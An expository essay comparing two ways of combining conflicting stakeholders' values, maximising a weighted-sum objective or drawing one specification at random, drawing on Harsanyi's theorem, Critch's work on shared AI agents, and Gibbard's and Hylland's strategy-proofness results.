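# Combining conflicting human values: one compromise objective or a random choice among them

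## The choice between merging value specifications and drawing one

Value aggregation is the problem of deciding what a single decision-maker, such as an agent or institution, should pursue when several people have a say and their values conflict. A couple who want different holidays but can take only one a year face this problem, as does a charity whose trustees disagree about which cause matters most. The people or groups whose values should count are the *stakeholders*. Each supplies a *value specification*, a stated objective that assigns every possible outcome a number for how good it is by that stakeholder's values.

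One method is to merge the specifications into a *blended objective*, usually their weighted sum, and pursue whatever scores highest on it. The other is to draw one specification at random, with probabilities fixed in advance, and pursue only that one. Social choice theorists, who study rules for turning many people's preferences into one decision, call the second method *random dictatorship*, or random ballot in voting.

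The question comes from voting theory and welfare economics, and AI researchers have taken it up because one system often serves many people. In *Policy Aggregation*, Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia (2024) look for one policy to adopt on behalf of several people with different reward functions (the numerical scores an AI system learns to maximise). The philosopher Robinson (2023), in *Moral disagreement and artificial intelligence*, imagines an all-purpose "AI Decider" that must act for people who disagree and who all carry equal weight.

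Robinson also separates conflicts that call for different treatment. If Alice thinks the cinema is open and Bob thinks it is closed, a sensible decider uses their opinions as evidence to estimate which is true. If Carla wants to ski on holiday and Dan wants to snorkel, there is no fact to estimate, and the decider needs a fair or acceptable settlement. Moral disagreement is harder because people dispute whether it resembles the cinema case or the holiday case. The comparison below treats merging and drawing as ways to settle the holiday kind of conflict, not to find out who is right.

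### Utilities, lotteries and attitudes to risk

To draw a specification at random, the decision-maker needs to know only each stakeholder's favourite outcome. Merging specifications requires numerical values for outcomes, as does any comparison between a sure outcome and a gamble, so it matters where those values come from.

The usual answer starts from choices among *lotteries*. A lottery is a probability distribution over outcomes, and its *expected utility* is the probability-weighted average of the utilities of those outcomes:

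$$EU(L) = \sum_k p_k \, u(O_k)$$

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that if a person's preferences among lotteries satisfy a few axioms, there is a utility function $u$ for which the person always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. The axioms require, for instance, that the person can compare any two lotteries and that the preferences do not form cycles. The function is unique except for its zero point and unit, which are also all that distinguish the Celsius and Fahrenheit scales. Economists call such a utility *cardinal* because ratios of its differences are meaningful for that person, but the axioms do not relate one person's unit to another's.

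Stefánsson, in *The Economics and Philosophy of Risk*, explains the measurement with someone who prefers apples to bananas and bananas to citrus. She chooses between a banana for certain and a gamble that yields an apple with probability $p$ and citrus otherwise. The $p$ that makes her indifferent gives the banana's place on the scale from citrus to apple. If it is 0.75, the banana is three quarters of the way up.

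A utility measured in this way already includes its owner's attitude to risk. For example, if a person turns down a coin flip between winning and losing £5,000, the theory represents her refusal with a utility function that is concave in money, meaning that each further pound adds less utility than the one before. Because the function already reflects her caution about money, she is neutral about risk in utility, so a gamble with an expected utility of 0.5 is as good to her as a sure outcome with a utility of 0.5. It is therefore a mistake to accept such utilities and then penalise a random draw because people dislike risk, since this counts the dislike twice.

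Stefánsson reports that some critics, including himself, reject the representation because they think two people can agree on the value of every sum of money and still disagree about a bet, if one enjoys gambling and the other detests it. On that view, a utility inferred from choices between gambles mixes a person's attitude to money with their attitude to gambling, and the two should be kept separate. The example below uses the standard interpretation.

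### Two stakeholders and three options

Suppose two stakeholders face three options, each written as a pair of utilities, the first for stakeholder 1 and the second for stakeholder 2.

- A pays (1, 0).
- B pays (0, 1).
- C pays (*c*, *c*), where *c* lies between 0 and 1.

Each stakeholder's utilities are scaled so that their favourite option has a utility of 1 and their worst a utility of 0. If C has a utility of *c*, each stakeholder is indifferent between C for certain and a gamble that yields their favourite with probability *c* and their worst option otherwise.

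A fair draw between A and B gives each stakeholder an expected utility of 0.5. Both stakeholders therefore prefer the middle option, C, to the draw when *c* = 0.6, but prefer the draw when *c* = 0.4.

The example is a small version of one by Heitzig and Simmons (2010), in *Some chance for consensus*. A body of ten must choose among A, B and C. Six favour A, four favour B, and all ten like C almost as much as their favourite. Drawing one ballot at random would select A with probability 60% and B with probability 40%. Heitzig and Simmons call an option a *potential consensus* if nobody prefers this lottery to it and at least one person strictly prefers it. Unequal factions make that test harder to pass. Suppose everyone values their favourite at 1 and the option they like least at 0. The six then expect 0.6 from the lottery, so C must be worth at least that much to them, whereas the four would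 accept anything above 0.4.

### What "compromise" can mean

"Compromise" can mean maximising a blended objective, choosing a halfway outcome or striking a bargain, and these can lead to different choices.

*Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) gives a method for merging stakeholders' values into one objective. It represents each stakeholder's values as a vector of weights on the features of an outcome, scales every vector to the same length, and takes the arithmetic mean. The resulting "community" utility serves as the objective for an allocation policy, and maximising it is equivalent to maximising the stakeholders' average utility. The scaling matters a good deal because it determines how much one person's unit of utility counts relative to another's. This requires an assumption about comparability that cannot be inferred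 from the choices among lotteries.

With equal weights, the blended objective gives A and B a score of 1 each and C a score of 2*c*. At *c* = 0.6, it selects C. At *c* = 0.4, C scores only 0.8, so the objective selects A or B, which gives one stakeholder everything and the other nothing. If *c* stays at 0.4 and the weights are 0.51 and 0.49, it always selects A. The formula of a blended objective combines both stakeholders' values, but the outcome it selects may be as one-sided as if one stakeholder had chosen alone.

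An *averaged outcome* is an actual outcome halfway between the stakeholders' favourites. If one flatmate wants the heating at 18 degrees and the other at 22, the averaged outcome is 20. Whether 20 also maximises the blended objective depends on the shape of their payoffs. The relevant theorem is Jensen's inequality, which concerns averages of curved functions. If discomfort grows with the square of the distance from one's ideal, the equally weighted sum peaks at 20. If each flatmate is content within one degree of the ideal and equally miserable everywhere else, 20 suits neither of them, and the sum is higher at 18 or 22. Carla and Dan have no useful midpoint, because a resort halfway between the mountains and the reef offers neither skiing nor snorkelling.

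In a *bargain* the stakeholders have to agree, and what they will agree to depends on the *fallback point*, which is what each of them gets if talks fail. In a standard model due to John Nash, the outcome is the option with the largest product of the stakeholders' gains over the fallback. Suppose the fallback is worth 0 to both. A and B then have a product of 0, and C has a product of *c*², so C wins at both *c* = 0.4 and *c* = 0.6. At 0.4, maximizing the sum would select a different option. If the stakeholders may also agree on lotteries, the fair draw has a product of 0.25, which beats C at 0.4 (0.16) but loses to it at 0.6 (0.36).

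*Intuitions of Compromise* (Moore, Choi and Levine, 2024) asked people whether the weighted sum or the product produces better compromises between groups that value different things. Participants strongly preferred the product's proposals. This is evidence about what people recognise as a fair settlement, and it counts against treating the weighted sum as the obvious meaning of "compromise".

### What "drawing at random" can mean

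A decision-maker using random selection can draw one stakeholder and follow that person's specification permanently, or make a new draw at each decision. It can also divide time or money among the specifications without chance, in proportion to the probability each would have had of being drawn.

Heitzig and Simmons (2020), in *Efficient democratic decisions via nondeterministic proportional consensus*, illustrate the contrast with a newlywed couple. Few people would flip a coin to decide which spouse rules the household for life. Flipping a coin for each everyday decision is more reasonable, because each flip matters less and the advantages even out, but it still would not lead the couple to a choice that suits them both.

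The two procedures can give the same expected utility. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, prove this for an AI model that answers a stream of queries, assuming each person's utility is linear in a fixed set of features. Drawing one person and deploying that person's ideal model gives everyone the same expected welfare as drawing a new person at every query, but the spread of results differs. Over 100 equally important decisions with two stakeholders, a single draw gives one of them all 100. Separate draws will usually give each between 40 and 60, and strict alternation gives each exactly 50.

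Alternation is a form of sharing, and *Fair mixing* (2017) uses the same mathematics for sharing and lotteries. A set of proportions that add up to one can stand for probabilities, shares of time or shares of another resource. In that model, each person either likes an outcome or does not, and a person's utility is the total share that goes to outcomes they like. The equivalence holds only where half the resource does half the good. Half the money for a bridge does not give people a way across, while half the money for a vaccination campaign may buy well over half the benefit if the campaign reaches the neediest people first. An even split of a budget is a candidate for C, but someone has to find out its *c*, whereas a fair coin yields 0.5 by construction.

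Sharing over time does not require chance. *Perpetual voting* does it by giving more weight to voters whom earlier decisions left dissatisfied. According to *Fair group decisions via non-deterministic proportional consensus*, deterministic rules tend to suppress minority positions unless they make this kind of adjustment.

### What it means for one method to perform better

Stakeholders may ask what each of them can expect, how large the total is, or how badly the worst-off person may end up. The table shows these for the three options. The worst payoff is measured after any draw.

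| Choice | Stakeholder 1 expects | Stakeholder 2 expects | Expected total | Worst payoff afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A for certain | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Fair draw between A and B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| C with *c* = 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| C with *c* = 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.4 |

At *c* = 0.6, an equally weighted blend selects C, which beats the draw in every column. At *c* = 0.4, no option is best in every column. A and the draw have the same total, but stakeholder 1 prefers A and stakeholder 2 prefers the draw. C is worse than the draw for both stakeholders in expectation, but it is the only option that guarantees each of them something.

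The numbers don't measure fairness, which depends on whether we judge prospects before the draw (*ex ante*) or results after it (*ex post*). A fair coin treats the two stakeholders identically *ex ante*, while simply choosing A does not. But if the coin lands on A, the *ex post* distribution is the same as if A had been imposed.

A rule is *strategy-proof* if no stakeholder can gain by misreporting their values. With *c* = 0.6 and a blended objective with weights 0.51 and 0.49, honest reports give C a score of 0.6, ahead of A at 0.51. If stakeholder 1 claims that C is worthless, C's score falls to 0.294, A wins, and stakeholder 1's payoff rises from 0.6 to 1. Stakeholder 2 cannot prevent this with any report on the scale from 0 to 1. Under the random draw, a false report makes a difference only if its author is drawn, and then the author gets something other than their favourite. The draw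 is therefore strategy-proof and the blend is not. The blend looked better in every column for this case, but those columns assumed honest reports.

Results for larger groups show a similar split. *Optimal Voting* (2026) proves under its assumptions that deterministic scoring rules, which award points for places in each voter's ranking, achieve at least as much expected total welfare as any other rule. Random dictatorship achieves the most among randomised scoring rules, provided that voters' utilities are independent and no option is favoured in advance. The paper studies randomised rules because they have other desirable properties.

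In a 2020 study, Heitzig and Simmons compared voting methods on several criteria by simulating more than 2.5 million group decisions with a mix of honest and strategic voters. Range voting adds up voters' ratings, which makes it a blended objective with equal weights. It gave voters an average satisfaction of about 67%, on a scale from 0 for their least-preferred option to 100 for their favourite. Random ballot gave 57%. Their own method, MaxParC, gave 61%. It also draws a ballot, but first lets voters move their share of the probability to a compromise option if enough others do so too. In over three quarters of cases, the average voter's utility under range voting exceeded the worst-off voter's by at least seven times the average utility lost by switching to MaxParC.

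That ratio suggests that the loss in average satisfaction is small compared with the inequality that range voting leaves in place. It does not measure how much of that inequality MaxParC removes, and the voters were simulated. Still, someone who cares about average satisfaction and someone who cares about the worst-off voter could choose different methods based on the same simulations.

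## The case for one blended objective

Range voting's high average satisfaction in simulations counts in its favour only if a group should maximise the sum of its members' utilities. The group could instead score options by the lowest payoff any member receives, or by the product of everyone's gains. The economist John Harsanyi gave the best-known argument for adding utilities. *Cardinal welfare, individualistic ethics, and interpersonal comparisons of utility* (Harsanyi, 1955) derives a weighted sum from three premises, none of which involves adding one person's utility to another's.

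### Harsanyi's theorem

The premises concern preferences among lotteries. Each stakeholder's preferences satisfy the expected-utility axioms, and so do the preferences of the group, meaning whoever or whatever decides on everyone's behalf. Finally, if every stakeholder is indifferent between two lotteries, the group is indifferent too. Economists call this last condition *Pareto indifference*. It follows that the group's utility for any outcome $O$ is

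$$W(O) = w_1 u_1(O) + w_2 u_2(O) + \dots + w_n u_n(O) + k$$

where the weights are fixed and the constant $k$ makes no difference to any choice.

To show why, we need only options A, B and C from the earlier example and a new option D that is worth 0 to both stakeholders. The group's zero point is arbitrary, so let its utility for D be 0. Call its utility $w_1$ for A and $w_2$ for B. We want its utility for C when *c* = 0.6.

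A coin flip between C and D gives each stakeholder an expected utility of 0.3. So does a lottery that yields A with probability 0.3, B with probability 0.3 and D with probability 0.4, because stakeholder 1 gains only from A and stakeholder 2 only from B. Both stakeholders are indifferent between the two lotteries, so the group must be indifferent as well. Since the group also maximises expected utility,

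$$0.5\,W(C) = 0.3\,w_1 + 0.3\,w_2$$

and therefore $W(C) = 0.6\,w_1 + 0.6\,w_2$, which is the weighted sum. The same steps work for any outcome worth $x$ to stakeholder 1 and $y$ to stakeholder 2. A coin flip between that outcome and D is as good for everyone as a lottery that yields A with probability $x/2$, B with probability $y/2$ and D otherwise, so the group's utility for the outcome is $w_1 x + w_2 y$.

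This argument is a shorter variant of the proof about two people dividing fruit that Gustafsson and Kowalczyk give in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (2025). They point out that Harsanyi's own proof relied on an unstated assumption, roughly that one can freely recombine different people's outcomes. The argument here relies on that assumption to introduce option D.

Hänni (2023), in *Harsányi’s Utilitarian Theorem*, avoids the assumption by treating each utility function as a list of numbers, one per outcome. Suppose the group's list had a component that no weighted sum of the members' lists, plus a constant, could reproduce. Shifting a little probability between outcomes in the direction of that component would then change the group's expected utility but no member's, which violates Pareto indifference. The group's list must therefore be a weighted sum of the members' lists,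 plus a constant.

Pareto indifference allows negative weights. For example, a group whose utility is minus the sum of its members' utilities satisfies it. Pivato, in *Weymark's Statement of Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem*, gives the conditions that rule this out. If the group must rank one lottery at least as high as another whenever every member does, no weight is negative. If the group must also prefer the first lottery when at least one member prefers it and nobody prefers the second, every weight is positive.

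The blog post *Harsanyi's trick* argues that the premises look harmless one at a time but together assume most of the conclusion. For example, one coin flip might give both stakeholders 1 on heads and both 0 on tails, while another gives 1 to only stakeholder 1 on heads and to only stakeholder 2 on tails. Each stakeholder expects 0.5 from either flip, so the premises require the group to be indifferent between them, even though only the first leaves the stakeholders equal. A group that cares about equality of results has a good reason to reject this. But the post's argument does not show that any premise is false, and as a reader replied beneath it, one could call any proof a trick for the same reason.

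Rejecting the sum has a drawback too. Suppose a group scores each outcome by its worst payoff and maximises the expected score. At *c* = 0.4 it chooses C, which scores 0.4, over a fair draw between A and B, which scores 0. But both stakeholders prefer the draw. The forum post *Harsanyi’s Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* uses this kind of conflict to argue that if the designers of an AI that acts for all of humanity add a separate term for equality to the weighted sum, the AI may choose something that everyone thinks is worse than an available alternative. (CEV is a proposal to give an AI the values that people would hold after reflection.)

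In his second argument for adding utilities, Harsanyi imagines an observer who ranks outcomes while facing an equal chance of being each stakeholder, with that person's tastes. Suppose she satisfies the expected-utility axioms and would share each person's preferences if she were certain to be that person. She then ranks outcomes by the stakeholders' average utility. A gives her an equal chance of 1 or 0, for an expected utility of 0.5. A fair draw between A and B also has an expected utility of 0.5, so she gains nothing by drawing a stakeholder at random instead of choosing A.

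Mongin and Pivato (2018) review several difficulties with this argument in *Social Evaluation Under Risk and Uncertainty*. An observer who sets aside all her own preferences may have no identity left from which to judge. She also needs a source for her attitude to risk, and different attitudes give different rankings.

### Why a draw cannot beat the maximised sum

Suppose the group accepts a weighted sum $W$ as its utility. If a lottery yields outcome $O_k$ with probability $p_k$, its expected score is

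$$E[W] = \sum_k p_k\,W(O_k) \le \max_k W(O_k)$$

because an average cannot exceed the largest number that goes into it. At least one outcome in the lottery therefore scores as high as the lottery itself.

A random dictatorship is a lottery over the stakeholders' favourite outcomes. Its expected score on a weighted sum of their utilities is an average of those outcomes' scores, so it can never exceed the score of the outcome that maximises the sum. This holds whether the utilities are concave or convex, because their shape affects only the scores being averaged.

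The difference can be large when the weights are unequal. Give stakeholder 1 a weight of 0.7 and stakeholder 2 a weight of 0.3, and let *c* = 0.4. A scores 0.7, B scores 0.3 and C scores 0.4. A draw that uses the weights as probabilities has an expected score of 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58, while the maximiser picks A and gets 0.7. The draw matches the maximiser only when every favourite it might pick has the top score, as happens with equal weights, where A and B tie.

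The draw can also be judged by a standard that does not fix the weights beforehand. The usual one is *Pareto optimality*, which here means that no alternative is better for both stakeholders. In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, Critch (2017) proves that a policy is Pareto optimal exactly when it maximises some weighted sum of the two expected utilities, provided that the decision-maker can also randomise between policies. At *c* = 0.6, the fair draw maximises no such sum, because C is better for both stakeholders. At *c* = 0.4, it maximises the sum with equal weights, but A and B each score as high as the draw on that sum, so it gives no reason to draw.

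The maximiser does not make every stakeholder better off. In the example with weights of 0.7 and 0.3, stakeholder 2 expects 0.3 from the draw and gets nothing from the maximiser. The weighted total rises because stakeholder 1's expected payoff goes from 0.7 to 1 and carries more weight. Stakeholder 2 has no reason to agree to the maximiser unless she already accepts that total as the standard.

A commenter on the forum post gives a starker case. One agent gets a utility of 1 if 90% of the universe becomes paperclips and 0 otherwise, and another has the same utility function for staples. If they fight, each has a 30% chance of winning. An AI that must leave neither worse off in expectation than a fight would cannot choose paperclips or staples for certain, but it could choose a 50/50 lottery between them. To do so on principle, it would have to prefer the lottery to both of its possible results,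 which no expected-utility maximiser can do.

Another participant proposed flipping a coin before building the AI, then building it to maximise the winner's objective. The first commenter agreed that this is technically possible but worried that the finished machine, though a perfectly coherent maximiser, would not embody the two agents' shared preference for the coin flip.

So the linearity argument is decisive only for someone who already wants the highest expected sum. Stakeholders who can withdraw may want something else. So may people who agree with the economist Peter Diamond that a group can reasonably prefer a fair coin flip to a sure choice because the flip gives everyone a chance.

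### Whether the sum measures anything, and with what weights

Amartya Sen and later John Weymark accepted Harsanyi's mathematics but denied that it supports utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome is the one with the greatest total well-being. In *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, Greaves distinguishes two complaints in their objection.

One complaint is that the utilities in the theorem come from rankings of lotteries, so their differences need not match differences in well-being. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk illustrate this with two outcomes that have the same total well-being. In one, two people have five units each. In the other, one has ten and the other none. If each person's utility is the square root of their well-being, the utilities add up to about 4.47 in the equal outcome and 3.16 in the unequal one, so the equal outcome has the higher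 sum. If utility is the square of well-being, the totals are 50 and 100, and the unequal outcome has the higher sum. The theorem allows both results, because it links a group's attitude to inequality with its members' attitude to risk without determining what either should be.

Harsanyi replied that Sen's position was a "camouflage operation" because Sen would use these utilities for every policy decision while refusing to call them welfare. Greaves concedes that this misses Sen's point but defends Harsanyi on other grounds. She argues that before decision theory, words such as "well-being" did not refer to a definite scale. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk relay her comparison with the sizes of boxes. People may agree which of two boxes is bigger, but "twice the size" could mean twice the side length or twice the volume until someone picks a measure. On this view, Harsanyi gave a vague term a precise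 meaning and did not confuse two quantities.

His measure has alternatives, though. One is the *time trade-off* method used in health economics, in which people are asked how many years in a given condition would be as good as one year in a good condition.

This complaint matters less for the choice between a blended objective and a random draw than it does for utilitarianism. The value specifications that stakeholders submit may concern art, wildlife or national honour rather than anyone's happiness. A weighted sum of them can serve as a group objective without measuring well-being, and the argument from linearity holds whatever the sum measures.

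The other complaint, which is more serious here, is that the theorem proves that weights exist but does not determine what they are. If all of stakeholder 2's utilities are multiplied by ten, they still represent her preferences just as accurately, but an unweighted sum now selects B over A. Greaves accepts this criticism but sets it aside to concentrate on the first. The three premises even allow weights of 1 and 0, which would let stakeholder 1 decide everything permanently. Critch similarly notes that serving one party with no regard for the other is Pareto optimal.

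Gustafsson and Kowalczyk derive equal weights by adding a principle of impartiality, which holds that two outcomes are equally good if they differ only in who has which level of well-being. Together with the theorem's other premises, this principle implies that everyone's utility depends on their well-being in the same way, so everyone must have the same attitude to risk. They call this consequence incredible, and stakeholders plainly differ in their attitudes to risk.

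Harsanyi's theorem therefore supports the general form of a blended objective better than it supports any particular one, because whoever writes the objective still has to choose the units of each utility.

### Stakeholders who disagree about the facts

The argument so far assumes that everyone assigns the same probabilities. Economists call such cases *risk*, as with a roulette wheel. They use *uncertainty* for cases such as a horse race, where people have to form their own probabilities and often disagree. According to Mongin and Pivato, Harsanyi's theorems do not extend well from risk to uncertainty.

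Critch shows what goes wrong with an example in which Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake for them. Each gets a utility of 30 from a whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Alice thinks there is a 90% chance the cake will look red to the robot and a 10% chance it will look green, while Bob believes the reverse. Each knows the other's view but isn't persuaded by it.

The table shows what Alice and Bob each expect, given their own beliefs, from three rules the robot could follow. This report adds the fair draw to Critch's example.

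| Rule | Alice expects | Bob expects |
|---|---|---|
| Draw one owner fairly, who takes the whole cake | 15 | 15 |
| Always split the cake | 20 | 20 |
| Give it all to Alice if it looks red, to Bob if it looks green | 27 | 27 |

The last rule is a bet that both owners are confident of winning, and both prefer it to splitting the cake. But a robot that maximises a sum of their utilities with fixed weights cannot follow it. With equal weights, the robot splits the cake whatever its colour, because half a cake each gives an average utility of 20, while a whole cake for one owner gives an average of 15. If the weights favour one owner strongly enough, that owner gets the whole cake whatever its colour. Critch finds that with any fixed weights, at least one owner is worse off than under the bet.

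He then proves what a Pareto-optimal policy must do instead. It has to judge each stakeholder's prospects by that stakeholder's own beliefs, and after each observation it has to multiply each person's weight by the probability that the person had given to that observation:

$$w_i^{\text{new}} \propto w_i \times P_i(\text{observation})$$

If the weights start at 0.5 each and the cake looks red, Alice's weight becomes 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and Bob's becomes 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. Rescaled to add up to 1, these are 0.9 and 0.1. Giving Alice the whole cake now scores 0.9 × 30 = 27, while splitting it scores 20, so the robot gives it to her. If the cake had looked green, Bob would have got it by the same calculation. Milder disagreement need not produce a bet. If Alice had been only 60% sure of red and Bob 60% sure of green, the weights after seeing a red cake would have been 0.6 and 0.4. Giving Alice the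 whole cake would then have scored 18, so the robot would still have split it.

The shifts compound. If Alice and Bob started with equal weights, then after three independent observations that Alice had given a 90% chance and Bob 10%, her weight would be 729 times his. The objective would then serve Alice almost exclusively because she had predicted better.

Critch's proof is related to random dictatorship because it imagines a weighted coin that has determined both how the world works and whose utility counts. Heads means that the world behaves as Alice believes and the robot should maximise her utility, and tails means the same for Bob. The robot cannot see the coin, so it infers the result from what it observes. The optimal policy for this imaginary problem is Pareto optimal for the real Alice and Bob. No coin exists, but the robot behaves as if it were gradually learning which owner a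 coin toss had selected.

Whether a group should honour such bets is open to dispute. Alice and Bob both expect 27, but they cannot both be right about the sensor. Whatever the true probability of red, the bet produces a total expected utility of 30 and splitting the cake produces 40. They agree to the bet only because they disagree about the facts. Greaves reports an argument by Philippe Mongin and Claude d'Aspremont that people have the final say on their own tastes, but that their empirical beliefs deserve no such deference. The forum poster makes a similar reply in the comments. An AI could estimate the probabilities better than anyone it serves, and then do what people would want if they knew what it knew. With one set of probabilities for everyone, Harsanyi's fixed weights apply again, and the robot splits the cake.

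That reply suits a trustee, who may overrule beneficiaries for their own good. Critch is concerned with parties who must first agree to share a machine, such as two nations that could each build their own. If Alice is certain enough of her forecast to reject an even split, they have no agreement, even if an impartial observer would have advised her to accept. Even for such parties, Critch's result requires each to know the other's beliefs and to have stopped revising their own, and he leaves open how to stop them from misreporting their beliefs to gain a larger share.

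## The case for drawing one specification at random

A random draw avoids the misreporting problem that Critch leaves open, because stakeholders report only a favourite outcome. It also doesn't require anyone to compare one person's utilities with another's.

The draw also gives each stakeholder influence in proportion to their weight. Ecoffet and Lehman (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, look for ways to train an AI agent whose designers are unsure which ethical theory is right. They want each theory to have *proportional say*, meaning its influence depends on the designers' credence in it (how likely they think it is to be right) and not on the scale of the scores it gives outcomes. A draw that uses credences as probabilities achieves this exactly, because a theory with a credence of 20% has a 20% chance of settling the choice, whether its scores run from 0 to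 1 or from 0 to a million.

Splitting a group also leaves its total probability of being drawn unchanged, while under some voting systems it changes the group's total voting power. Ecoffet and Lehman give the example of an agent with a credence of 40% in deontology, which judges acts by moral rules, and 60% in utilitarianism. Suppose each theory gets voting credits equal to its credence, and casting *v* votes uses *v*² credits. Deontology then has √0.4 ≈ 0.63 votes and utilitarianism has √0.6 ≈ 0.77, so utilitarianism wins. Suppose the designers then notice that deontology comes in two versions, each with a credence of 20%, which agree about the case at hand. Together these have 2 × √0.2 ≈ 0.89 votes, so deontology wins although the total credence in it has not changed. In a random draw, the two versions would still have a joint probability of 40%.

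Supporters of the random draw care most about minorities. If two stakeholders with weights of 0.8 and 0.2 always want opposite things equally strongly, a weighted sum favours the first every time. A separate draw for each decision gives the second their way in about a fifth of decisions.

### How exaggeration pays under a weighted sum

Suppose three councillors with equal weights must decide what to build on a vacant plot. The table shows their true utilities.

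| | Park | Pool | Library |
|---|---|---|---|
| Councillor 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Councillor 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Councillor 3 | 0.9 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 1.9 | 1 | 2.6 |

If everyone is honest, the library has the highest total and wins. But if councillor 1 claims that the library is worth nothing to her, its total falls to 1.8 and the park wins with 1.9. Her payoff rises from 0.8 to 1, while councillor 2's falls from 0.8 to 0. Councillor 2 could have prevented this by exaggerating his rating of the library to 1, which would have raised its total to 2.0, but he would have had to anticipate her lie. Lederer (2025), in *Strategyproof Randomized Social Choice for Restricted Sets of Utility Functions*, points out that such manipulation makes voting unfair, because people differ in their means of finding out what others want and working out the best lie.

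Under an equal draw, councillor 1 cannot exaggerate her dislike of the library, because she names only her favourite project on the ballot.

With honest reports, the draw has an expected total of (1.9 + 1 + 2.6) / 3 ≈ 1.83, slightly below the 1.9 that the weighted sum gives even after councillor 1's successful lie. Someone who cares only about the total would need to expect worse lies than this one to prefer the draw.

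### Gibbard's theorem and Hylland's extension

A rule that keeps people honest and also uses their second choices would be better, but the philosopher Allan Gibbard (1977) proved in *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance* that very few such rules are possible.

In his setting, a group must choose exactly one option from a finite set. Each voter ranks the options without ties, and a *decision scheme* turns the rankings into a lottery over the options. The scheme is strategy-proof if no voter can gain by submitting a false ranking, whatever the others submit and whatever utilities her true ranking reflects.

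Gibbard proved that every strategy-proof decision scheme is a probability mixture of *unilateral* schemes, in which only one voter's ballot has any effect, and *duple* schemes, in which only two options, fixed in advance, can ever win. For example, picking two options at random and holding a majority vote between them is a mixture of duple schemes. With only two options left, nobody can do better than vote for the one they prefer.

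Gibbard credits Hugo Sonnenschein with a corollary that singles out the random draw. Suppose there are at least three options and the scheme never chooses an option when there is another that every voter prefers. Then a strategy-proof scheme must be a random dictatorship, in which each voter has a fixed probability of being drawn and the drawn voter's first choice wins.

The proof from the theorem is short. The mixture cannot include a duple scheme, because that would leave some probability on the scheme's two options even when everyone preferred a third. If a unilateral scheme gave some probability to its voter's second choice, that option could be one that everyone ranks below her first, because the other voters might rank the options exactly as she does. Since the scheme ignores the other ballots, it must always give all the probability to her first choice. If the rule must also treat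 all voters equally, it must be the draw with equal probabilities.

The condition about unanimously worse options is stronger than necessary. *Strategy-Proof Probabilistic Social Choice Correspondences under Conditional Expected Utility* (2026) states Gibbard's result with a weaker condition, *unanimity*, which requires only that an option wins for certain if everyone ranks it first. The paper then extends the result to rules that select sets of options.

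Rankings don't show how strongly people prefer one option to another. In the example with options A, B and C, both stakeholders rank C second whether it is worth 0.4 or 0.6 to them, so no rule based on rankings can choose C in one case and the draw in the other. Asking for the numbers does not help, as Aanund Hylland proved in an unpublished 1980 paper. Dutta, Peters and Sen (2005) set out his theorem in *Strategy-proof Cardinal Decision Schemes*. It assumes that there are at least three options, and that each person has a single favourite, reports a utility function scaled from 0 to 1, and compares lotteries by expected utility. A rule may use the reported numbers in any way to produce a lottery, but it is strategy-proof (no one can gain by misreporting) and unanimous if and only if it is a random dictatorship. To meet both conditions, a rule that asks the stakeholders for *c* must therefore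 ignore their answers.

Dutta and his co-authors also offered a simpler proof, but in a 2008 erratum Dutta, Peters and Sen acknowledged that they had swapped the order of two limits without justification. They could repair the proof by adding an assumption, for instance that an option everyone ranks last gets no probability, but could not make their method work without one. The erratum concerns their proof, not Hylland's. Nandeibam (2013), in *The structure of decision schemes with cardinal preferences*, uses a different approach and allows ties. He shows that under any strategy-proof and unanimous rule, two groups with no members in common that join forces have the sum of their powers, which is close to a formal version of proportional say.

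Hylland's result relies on people being able to make arbitrarily fine distinctions. Dutta and colleagues instead assume that utilities come only in steps of a fixed size η, and construct a strategy-proof rule for two voters and three options that sometimes selects the middle option. The middle option can get a probability of up to η/(1 + η), which is 20% if utilities come in quarters and 11% if they come in eighths. This limit shrinks towards zero as the steps get smaller.

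Gibbard listed the draw among his "unattractive examples" and called mixtures of unilateral and duple schemes "grossly defective as a way of making community decisions". His point was that securing honest reports requires giving up too much. A supporter of the draw can accept the proof and conclude instead that the draw is the only reasonable rule for anyone who needs honest reports and equal treatment. The theorem cannot settle who is right, because that depends on how much people would lie under the alternatives and how much damage the lies would do.

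### Drawing among moral theories

A person who is unsure which moral theory is right faces a similar problem, with theories in place of stakeholders. One well-known proposal is to maximise *expected choice-worthiness*, a blended objective that weights each theory by the person's credence in it.

*Sortition Model of Moral Uncertainty*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests choosing a moral theory by random draw instead. Suppose someone has a credence of 1% in Kantian ethics, 30.42% in average utilitarianism and 68.58% in total utilitarianism. She lays these out end to end on a scale from 0 to 100 and picks a random number on it. If the number is 31, she follows average utilitarianism. She draws again when her credences change, or at regular intervals such as once a day.

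The post's author claims that this model is quick and fair, needs no common scale for the theories, and stops a theory with 50% credence from always overruling one with 49%. The model also makes a person less fanatical. When someone maximises expected choice-worthiness, a theory she thinks very unlikely can still determine her choices if it implies that enough is at stake. A commenter compares this to a pushy friend who always gets to choose where the group has dinner. Even so, the author isn't convinced by the model and thinks some version of expected choice-worthiness is probably better.

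The draw's indifference to stakes also counts against it. Another commenter imagines a person divided equally between average and total utilitarianism. One option scores +5 on the first theory and −100 on the second, while doing nothing scores 0 on both. The draw selects the first option half the time. This is a good objection if the two scales are comparable. If they aren't, the loss of 100 can't be said to be larger than the gain of 5, and people who favour the draw usually do so because they doubt that such comparisons are possible.

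Ties cause a different problem. Suppose the theory drawn permits both punching someone and not punching them, while every other theory forbids the punch. Breaking the tie with a coin flip might select the punch, although no theory ranks it above not punching. To avoid this, the person can draw a second theory to choose among the options that the first ranks equally, then a third, until one option remains. Social choice theorists call this *random serial dictatorship*. It is strategy-proof and never selects an option if another is at least as good for everyone and better for someone.

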